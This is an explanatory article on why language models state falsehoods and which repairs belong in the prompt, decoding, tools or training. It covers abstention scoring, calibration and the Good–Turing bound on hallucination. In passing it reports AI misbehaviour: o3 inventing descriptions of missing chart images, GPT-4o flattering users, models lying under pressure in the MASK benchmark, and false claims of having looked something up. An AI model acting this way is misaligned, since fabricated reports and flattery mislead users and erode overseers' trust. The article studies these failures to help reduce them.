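# Which honesty failures of language models need changes to the system rather than more training

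## The parts of a language-model system and what counts as an honesty failure

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run one or more of these models inside a larger program, which passes them the user's question and displays the reply. Many replies are correct, but others confidently state falsehoods or report work that the model never did, and readers often cannot tell from the wording which replies are correct.

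To reduce false statements, developers can train the model further or change the system. A system change can be an architectural fix, which alters the design of the model itself, or a scaffolding fix, which alters only the software around the model and leaves the model's learned numbers unchanged. The choice depends partly on where in the system the false statement arose.

### From question to answer

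Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), to which Kalai contributed, reports the result.

The question first passes through the interface, which includes everything that decides what reaches the model and what happens to its output. The interface may also choose the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The interface also assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process. This typically includes a system message from the company that runs the model, a developer message from whoever built the application, the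 conversation so far, any files, and descriptions of the available tools. ChatGPT had web browsing on by default, but many outside programs called the same models without it. So depending on where a user asked the question about Kalai, it could reach a model that was able to look up the date or one that had only its training to rely on.

The tokenizer, a fixed program, then cuts the context into numbered units called tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a single character. The model receives each token's number instead of its letters.

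The weights do the next step. They are the numbers learned in training, often many billions of them, and they turn the sequence of tokens into an internal state. The last matrix of the model, the output layer (also called the unembedding), turns that state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

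Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the system. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5.

Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these scores. It can always take the highest-scoring token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The system adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. If the model assigns a small probability to each of many dates, sampling can produce a different birthday each time, and each will read as fluently as a date the model saw often in training.

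Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to show how much can hang on that last draw. A user tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". Several questions later the user asks for the number. If decoding is deterministic up to that point and random afterwards, repeated games can end in different numbers, although the model's state was identical in every game until the final reply. No particular number can have been fixed in advance. The model's report of its "original choice" therefore describes an event that did not happen. (A model that writes private reasoning before it replies could record a number there, and the argument would not apply.)

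Finally, the interface checks whether the output contains a request to run a tool, such as a web search. If it does, the interface runs the tool, adds the result to the context and starts the cycle again. Otherwise it displays the text. The model generates a sentence like "I checked his university page" token by token, as it does any other sentence, so confirming that a search took place requires checking the software's logs.

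### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining produces the first usable set of weights. The training program takes a passage of text, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text. This reduces the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. As OpenAI points out, statements in the training text are not labeled true or false, and a false sentence shifts the weights in the same way as a true one. Pretraining does teach regular patterns well, such as spelling and closing brackets, which large models rarely get wrong.

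Fine-tuning is any further training of the weights after that, using examples or rewards. To train on examples, developers collect questions with the replies they want and train the model to produce those replies. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that first test a model on the training questions and then use "I don't know" as the wanted reply for questions beyond its knowledge. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, the model produces its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One such method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. A model that is right with probability $p$ therefore scores $2p-1$ on average by answering, which is better than declining only when $p$ is above one half. Both kinds of fine-tuning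 change only the weights, leaving the tokenizer, the decoding procedure and the interface as they were.

### What counts as an honesty failure

An honesty failure is an output that misstates the world or the model's own state or actions when the system could have been right or could have admitted that it did not know. Any system can print "I don't know" in reply to anything, so a misstatement counts as an honesty failure only if the right answer or a usable sign of doubt was available somewhere in the system, whether in the weights, the prompt or a tool log. Five such failures recur below.

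- A model invents facts, as when the chatbot in OpenAI's test also gave three wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.
- A model ignores its own uncertainty and states flatly an answer that its scores mark as little better than a guess.
- A model miscounts the letters in a word that reached it as one or two tokens.
- A model gives a forced answer because the software accepts only "yes" or "no" and leaves no room for "unclear".
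- A model describes a file it never received: when OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, its o3 model gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, and its successor gpt-5-thinking 9%.

A plain error does not meet the last condition. If every source in the training text gave the same wrong date for a treaty, a model would repeat it with high and well-founded confidence, and nothing in the system would signal a problem. It is hard to say how common such cases are. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) assumes, as a simplification, that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief learned in training. If that is right, the system should contain some sign of doubt for many of its wrong answers.

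False statements in fiction and role-play are not honesty failures either. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speaker and listener understand are not the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so false sentences in it are not dishonest.

Researchers have defined "honesty" in several ways. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reduces these definitions to two abilities, self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression (putting what one knows faithfully into words). Ignored uncertainty can come from a lack of either, since the model may have no usable signal of doubt, or may have one but not express it in the text.

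### Hallucination, lying and the dispute over intent

"Hallucination" is the most common name for false output, but its meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if true. Many people now use it for any fluent falsehood, as in OpenAI's wording, "plausible but false statements". An answer can therefore be a hallucination under one definition and not another. For example, if a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination in the summarisation sense because it contradicts the passage, but not in the later sense because it is true.

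Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by making the standard explicit. An evaluator names a reference world (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. The definition is clear and easy to apply, but it doesn't take into account the information available to the system, so plain errors and honesty failures both count as hallucinations. Much also depends on what the evaluator includes in the reference world. For example, a model might give a correct date but falsely add that it looked the date up. An evaluator who checks only the date will miss the false claim, but one who includes a log of the model's actions in the reference world, as Liu and colleagues allow, can detect it.

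Lying, a narrower category, means asserting something that one's own internal evidence contradicts. A model can therefore say something false without lying, or lie by saying something true that it believes is false. Whether lying also requires an intention to deceive is an old question. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the four conditions of the traditional definition: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that other person to believe it. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have recently argued that the fourth condition is unnecessary.

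AI researchers disagree on the same point. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, include intent in their definition. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, leave it out and count any false statement the model believes to be false. Others use neither belief nor intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional account from the study of animal behaviour, which defines deception as a misrepresentation that causes some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It uses this account because researchers have not settled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful.

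OpenAI has used both approaches within three months. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 classes a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition doesn't mention intent, so the invented chart descriptions count as deceptive. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behaviour, defines lying as making "intentionally untrue statements" or deliberately withholding information (OpenAI, 2025). It is not clear that the chart descriptions are lies under this definition, but they would breach a separate rule that the model be forthright about its knowledge and actions.

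Shkolnikov uses a thought experiment to argue for keeping intent as a criterion. One coin flip decides whether a program announces that it will trade on inside information, and a second decides whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the output reads like a plan to trade and conceal it, although nothing in the program favours concealment. The same can happen on a smaller scale in a language model. Its scores may favour the true answer, but sampling may still draw a false one that contradicts the model's own evidence.

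The camps differ less when it comes to measurement. Ren and colleagues first give a model a prompt that supplies a reason to misstate some fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count the first statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They build the motive to mislead into the scenarios and do not check for intent case by case, so they are scoring contradiction. Their results still show that honesty in this sense is separate from knowledge. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

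All these tests depend on what a model believes, which is hard to determine. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may have come to believe the claim or learned to make it as a reflex, with no belief involved. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play.

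It makes sense to leave intent out of the definition of an honesty failure when the goal is to choose a repair. A tokenizer has no intentions, and a developer can supply a missing file without knowing what the model believed about it. However, this definition puts a miscounted letter and a calculated deception in the same class, so anyone worried about models that pursue hidden aims will need finer distinctions.

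### Abstention, coverage, selective risk and calibration

A system that lacks an answer can decline to give one, which is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to partial forms such as "I can't answer, but it might be...". It lists three reasons to abstain: the question has no answer, the model is not confident enough, or answering would go against human values. Only the first two are relevant to honesty failures.

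Two numbers describe how well a system abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those it does answer. With $N$ questions, of which the system answers a set $A$, and with $e_i = 1$ for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i$$

Take 100 questions. The system answers 60 and gets 45 of those right. Coverage is 60%, and selective risk is 15/60, or 25%.

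Both numbers are necessary because single scores reward the wrong behavior. In the example, 15 of the 100 questions end in a false answer, a hallucination rate of 15%. If the system withholds 20 of its 60 answers at random, it removes on average 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the hallucination rate falls to 10%. Selective risk stays at 25%, as it should, because the system has become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If 12 of the 20 withheld answers had been wrong, selective risk would have fallen to 3/40, or 7.5%.

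Accuracy over all questions misleads in the other direction, because it counts an abstention the same as a false answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI found that its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy, but its selective risk is about 76% at 99% coverage, against 54% at 48% coverage for the newer one. These figures do not show which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison holds coverage fixed, because a system that answers nearly everything might do just as well if it kept only its most confident answers.

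Calibration is a property of the confidence attached to answers, whether the model states it in words or the system computes it from the scores. A system is calibrated if, among all answers given with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by bin size. If the system in the example attached 95% confidence to each of its 60 answers and 75% of them were right, the error would be 20 percentage points.

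Good calibration does not guarantee good abstention. If that system had given every answer 75% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could have separated the 45 right answers from the 15 wrong ones. If it had instead given the right answers 99% and the wrong ones 98%, it would have been poorly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would have removed every error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three tasks: finding a score that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, calibrating that score, and setting the threshold below which the system withholds the answer.

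## How to tell where a failure comes from

To find a part of the system where a repair works, a developer can change one part at a time, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the failure goes away. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers that the shop closes at six when it closes at eight. The developer resends the question with the opening hours added to the prompt, then with the original prompt and a further-trained model, then with the original prompt and model but a decoder that always picks the highest-scoring token. If only adding the hours corrects the answer, the repair belongs in the prompt.

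### Changing one part at a time

Anthropic used this method in April 2026, after users complained that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One of a broad set of tests showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew a recent instruction to keep replies short.

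A drop that small could be chance. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) set the date in nine models' system prompts to each day of 2024, changing nothing else, and asked questions whose answers did not depend on the date. The gap between a model's best and worst day reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics. These are extremes over a whole year, so two dates picked at random would usually differ by less. Still, the developer needs to make an irrelevant change to the same part as a control, to see how much scores move anyway. Dates that helped one model did not tend to help another, so Anthropic's 3% drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models.

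The change should also be narrow. Adding enough warnings to a prompt will suppress almost any behavior, so a fix that works this way is weak evidence about what caused the failure.

### Where a repair works and where the failure began

A successful change shows where a failure can be repaired, but the failure may have started elsewhere. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that an OpenAI employee first blamed the system message and called a new one the "antidote". Willison (2025) later quoted the company's fuller account, in which the new system message quickly reduced much of the harm, but the full repair was to bring back the previous model. The update had changed the model itself, though the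 old system message may also have contributed, since it included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone.

One failure can have several causes, so testing one change at a time can mislead. If a failure needs two causes at once, removing either one fixes it, and each looks like the whole explanation. Anthropic's length instruction, for example, caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes". If either of two causes is enough by itself, removing only one changes nothing, and both can be wrongly ruled out. A chatbot that never received a contract and may only reply "yes" or "no" will still fail after someone supplies the contract if the contract doesn't settle the question, because it still can't say so. When single changes fail, pairs of changes are worth trying.

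Separate faults can also look like one. The complaints about Claude Code came from three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasoned, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and the length instruction. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The fault can also be in the infrastructure that runs the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three such bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers that year.

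A single failure may also have more than one repair, each acting on a different part of the system. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave models unanswerable questions along with instructions to answer confidently. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, made up answers to half of them. Telling it to abstain when evidence was insufficient cut this to zero. Adding an outside program that blocked poorly supported answers, without changing the prompt, cut it to 10%. These results come from only ten questions.

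### Three conditions

It helps to ask what information the system had and whether it could have expressed it. There are three possibilities.

- The information is missing from both the context and the weights, as when a user asks about a file that never arrived.
- The information is present, but no permitted output can express it, as with a forced "yes" or "no".
- The information is present and the model is free to express it, but it says something else.

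If the model lacks information, it has to get it, usually from the prompt or a tool. If the model can't give the answer because its outputs are restricted, it needs a wider choice of outputs. If it has the information and is free to give it, rewording the prompt, changing the decoding or training the model more may all help.

Better prompt wording can help a model state a fact it has, but it can't supply a missing one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three small models in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked each question six times and counted the answer as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. When they altered the prompts, for example by adding typos or wrong answers to other questions, the models got 4% to 24% of the known answers wrong. Even a request for factual and precise answers could cause errors: one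 model changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The researchers then added a line telling the models to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known answers, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones.

### The argument from identical contexts

For some missing information, no amount of training can produce the right answer. The argument has four premises.

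1. With the weights and decoding settings fixed, the probability of each answer depends only on the context.
2. Two situations can give the model exactly the same context.
3. The right answer can nevertheless differ between them.
4. Training changes only the weights.

From the first two premises, the model gives any particular answer with the same probability in both situations. Call the context $c$ and the two right answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. Since the probabilities of different answers cannot add up to more than one,

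$$p(a_1 \mid c) + p(a_2 \mid c) \le 1.$$

If the situations are equally common, average accuracy is half of this sum, so it cannot exceed 50%. A model that is always right in one situation must always be wrong in the other. This limit holds for any weights, so by the fourth premise training cannot fix the problem.

The same reasoning works for any number of situations. If situation $s$ occurs with frequency $q_s$ and has the right answer $a_s$, then

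$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_s q_s\, p(a_s \mid c) \;\le\; \max_a \sum_{s:\,a_s=a} q_s.$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of always giving the answer that is right most often. Random sampling cannot beat it, because the draw doesn't depend on the situation.

"I don't know" is an honest answer in all of these situations, so training can teach the model to say it, though that may take some work. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Even if this kind of training worked perfectly, the user still wouldn't get the fact.

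The argument applies only to facts that can vary while the context stays the same. Adam Kalai's birthday does not depend on who asks or when, so further training could store it in the weights. OpenAI's mathematical account of hallucination leaves out cases where the answer does vary in this way. Its example is a user who asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about cellphones.

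### Asking for today's date

Suppose a model has no tools and nothing in its context indicates the date. If users ask it for today's date equally often on each of 365 days, any fixed answer is right about 0.3% of the time (1 day in 365), and guessing at random does no better. Under the TruthRL scoring described earlier, naming a date scores an average of 2/365 − 1, or about −0.99, while declining scores 0. Training would therefore push the model toward declining, but the model couldn't learn the date under any scoring rule. Adding the current date to the prompt, such as "Today is 14 March 2026", makes the context different each day, so the model can answer correctly every day.

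A company could instead retrain the model every night with the new date. This is consistent with the argument, since different weights would then be answering on different days, but it would cost far more than giving the model the date in one line of text.

*I am using the GPT-4.0 model with Azure AI Foundry* (Deepankar, 2025) describes a hospital booking bot that seemed to take its date from the time of its training. Telling it to fetch the date from the internet did not help, but stating the date did. Some products now add the date automatically. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had the date even when they left the system prompt empty, because OpenAI's servers inserted it out of the user's sight. A missing date can also cause other mistakes. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) recalls that the company's AI judges rejected a real research finding because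 its dates seemed to be in the future, and stopped making this mistake once they were given the current date.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, ran a version of the example with years. They found that a small open model, OLMo2-1B, said the year was 2023, the most common year in its fine-tuning data. When they moved every year in that data forward by 200, the retrained model said 2223. So the particular wrong answer comes from training, although the practical repair is in the prompt.

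They then added a line giving the current year and tested it with 351 different years. The model repeated the right year 50.7% of the time. A version fine-tuned on examples that included a similar line reached 94.6%, and several larger models reached 100%. The line makes a right answer possible, but the model doesn't always use it, and training can help it do so.

Even then, the line had little effect on verb tense. The researchers also had models complete phrases such as "In 2030 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense. The year implied by the tense matched the year in the prompt only 1.7% of the time, even for the version trained with such lines. The model would give the year as 2041 when told so, but it still completed sentences about 2030 as if that year were in the future. A developer who only asked the model what year it was would think the problem was solved.

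### Harder cases

The context often contains clues to the date. A user's mention of Christmas Day gives the model the day and month, but not the year. A mention of December alone raises the best possible chance of guessing the day from 1 in 365 to 1 in 31. A model might also estimate the year from the end of its training data, but it may lack an accurate date for that. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 as the end of its data, while Anthropic gave January 2025.

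Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 were right 35% to 62% of the time when the supplied documents did not contain enough to answer. Some questions were yes-or-no and could be guessed, some documents held clues or filled a gap in what the model already knew, and the models had learned many of the answers in training. So a developer can't conclude that information is missing from the system just because it is missing from the documents.

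The argument applies to each run of a model separately, even when the model can call a clock. On the first run, the context is the same every day, and the model produces the same request. The interface then adds the clock's reading to the context, so on the second run the context differs from day to day and the model can answer correctly. Training matters here because the model has to learn to make the request. A model with a search tool may also fail to make the request. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that a model may wrongly infer that its training data is enough for a question that needs fresh information. A developer can test for this by forcing the call and checking whether the answer improves.

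Knowledge that is stored but hard to retrieve is more difficult to diagnose. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, with the answer removed. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, including two in reverse (for example, asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where Oasis played its first gig). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

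The one-change test is harder to interpret when the change is pasting a fact into the prompt. If that corrects the answer, the fact may have been missing from the weights, or it may have been there all along. Changes that don't give the answer away, such as rephrasing the question or allowing more reasoning, are better to try first. If one of these works reliably, the model probably had the fact, or enough related knowledge to infer it. If none does, the fact may still be there, but the developer can treat it as missing for practical purposes.

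### Can the parts be separated?

One objection is that the parts of a language model are too entangled for this kind of test. The weights are trained on one tokenizer's numbering and would produce nonsense with another's, so a developer who wants to try a new tokenizer has to retrain the model, which changes the weights too. The same goes for most changes to the architecture. Training can also make the weights compensate for a limitation elsewhere in the system, as when reasoning models count letters correctly although they receive tokens instead of individual letters.

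This is a good reason to be cautious about saying where a failure began, but it is less of a problem when choosing a repair. The developer can train two models on the same data, one with each tokenizer, and compare them. The comparison includes whatever effect the tokenizer had on the weights, which the developer needs to know before making the change.

The argument from identical contexts also still holds, because it applies to all possible weights, however the model learned them. In the experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues, the prompt and the training together produced the 94.6%, and there is no obvious way to tell how much each contributed. But without the line giving the year, the context would have been the same for all 351 target years, and a model that always gave the same year could have matched only one of them.

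## Why trained models guess at facts

A model could store birthdays in its weights, yet models still make them up. In the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that pretraining leads a model to state falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards it for guessing.

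### From writing answers to judging them

The argument about pretraining starts with the task of judging whether a proposed answer to a question is valid, which is easier than producing an answer such as Kalai's birthday. Any language model can do this without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every possible reply. The researchers treat a reply as valid if its probability is above one divided by the number of plausible wrong replies, and as invalid otherwise. For a birthday, that threshold is 1/364 (ignoring leap years).

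They then imagine a test of this classifier. Half of the examples are valid replies from the same source as the training text, and half are wrong replies picked at random. If the classifier does badly on the test, the model must also do badly at writing answers:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own replies that are false.
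- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $V_c$ is the set of valid replies to question $c$, and $E_c$ is the set of plausible wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.5%.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all replies above the threshold and how often those replies occur in the source.

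The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. The test includes the same date with a probability of 1/728, so the model writes it more than twice as often as the test includes it.

Suppose the classifier rejects a true date. The source then contains true replies that the model rates low. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gives low-rated replies the same total probability as the source does. Each low-rated reply gets at most 1/364, so valid ones account for very little of that total and nearly all of it goes to false ones.

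Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If a model gave its high-rated replies too much probability overall, scaling them all down would bring its predictions closer to the training text, and training tends to make such easy improvements. A small $\delta$ is a weaker property than calibration as defined earlier, because $\delta$ compares only one pair of totals.

Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often. The source always gives the true birthday, but the training text covered only 80 of the people, and the model memorized those. For each of the other 20, it gives all 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The true dates of these 20 people make up 10% of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%, and $\delta$ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least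 20% minus 0.5%, or 19.5%. Its actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### Facts seen only once

Nobody has a list of the birthdays missing from a training set, but we can estimate how often the next birthday mentioned will be one the model has never seen. A good estimate is the share of birthday mentions in the training set whose birthday appears only once. This works because if we set aside one mention at random, its birthday is new to the rest of the set only if it appeared exactly once. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

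OpenAI uses it to turn the general bound into one that a developer could compute from the training text. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $sr$ (the singleton rate) the share of them whose question the text answers exactly once. For facts that follow no pattern, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

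Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. Then $sr$ is 20%. The second term is 0.5%, and the third, which allows for chance in what ended up in the text, is 1.5%. Subtracting both from 20% shows that a calibrated model must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. This bound is close to the best possible, since the researchers describe a calibrated model that would get at most 20.1% wrong.

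The allowance for luck matters a lot in smaller collections. With 1 million mentions and the same 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 8%, and with 1,000 mentions the formula gives no guarantee.

The number of birthdays a model saw only once matters because it indicates how many others the model never saw. The model may well memorize the ones it saw once and get them right.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and pointed out that it leaves many errors unexplained. Titles of research articles usually appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other articles' references, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. There is also no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since it can learn the rule. A different architecture or training method may help with these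 errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 facts about films. They varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a rate this far below the once-seen share because miscalibration rose too. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, in some cases as few as 5%, which makes a model overconfident about facts it has seen. This cut false statements by up to 40% while the share of once-seen facts stayed the same. They found similar effects when fine-tuning larger language models on short biographies, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 6 of 8 setups. The miscalibration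 term therefore seems to matter in practice as well as in the proof.

The general bound also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. OpenAI's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so if both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. This is the argument from identical contexts again, and the fix is a model that uses more of the preceding text. The bound also applies to coded messages. A model that can't break the code can't tell a right decryption from a wrong one, so if it is calibrated to text that gives decryptions, it will make them up.

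### Why grading rewards a guess

Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know" about people it never read about. OpenAI also claims that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40, gets 4 right by luck, and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it gave users 36 false answers.

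"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper from OpenAI, examines ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer. The paper concludes that adding a few special tests for hallucination will do little while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

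The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much these scores affect the models people use. Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical", and a survey of ten benchmarks can't measure their effect on training. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini, despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, is also some evidence that developers can resist the incentive.

### How large the penalty should be

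A test can make abstaining worthwhile by taking points away for wrong answers. Let $t$ be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The $-pt$ terms cancel, leaving $p > t$.

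For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer would earn 0.6 points on average, so the model should give it. At 80% confidence, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points even with the penalty. TruthRL's scoring, described earlier, is the case $t = 0.5$.

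Exams have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. OpenAI adds that the question should state the threshold, $t$, and that developers should do this in the benchmarks they already care about. The right behavior depends on $t$. A model that is 60% sure should answer if $t$ is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.75, but it can't tell which case it is in unless the prompt gives $t$. When the prompt does, one model can do well at every threshold, and an evaluator can check whether it answers fewer questions, and gets a larger share of those right, as $t$ rises.

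### Open rubrics and the Nature version

The four researchers developed this proposal in a 2026 version of the paper for *Nature*, which Georgia Tech announced under the title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. They call a scoring rule stated in the prompt an open rubric. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the wording gives partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. At $t = 0.75$, the model is told to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that abstaining counts as 75% correct. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining, so it should still abstain. The two scoring rules always favor the same choice, because subtracting $t$ from every partial-credit score and dividing by $1-t$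 gives the penalty scores.

The new version includes a case study that gave four frontier models all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with different instructions about abstaining, according to the notes that accompany its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But they still abstained far too little at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where each scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question. A model scores that low only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold. So at the 0.75 threshold, more than a quarter of the answers the models gave were wrong.

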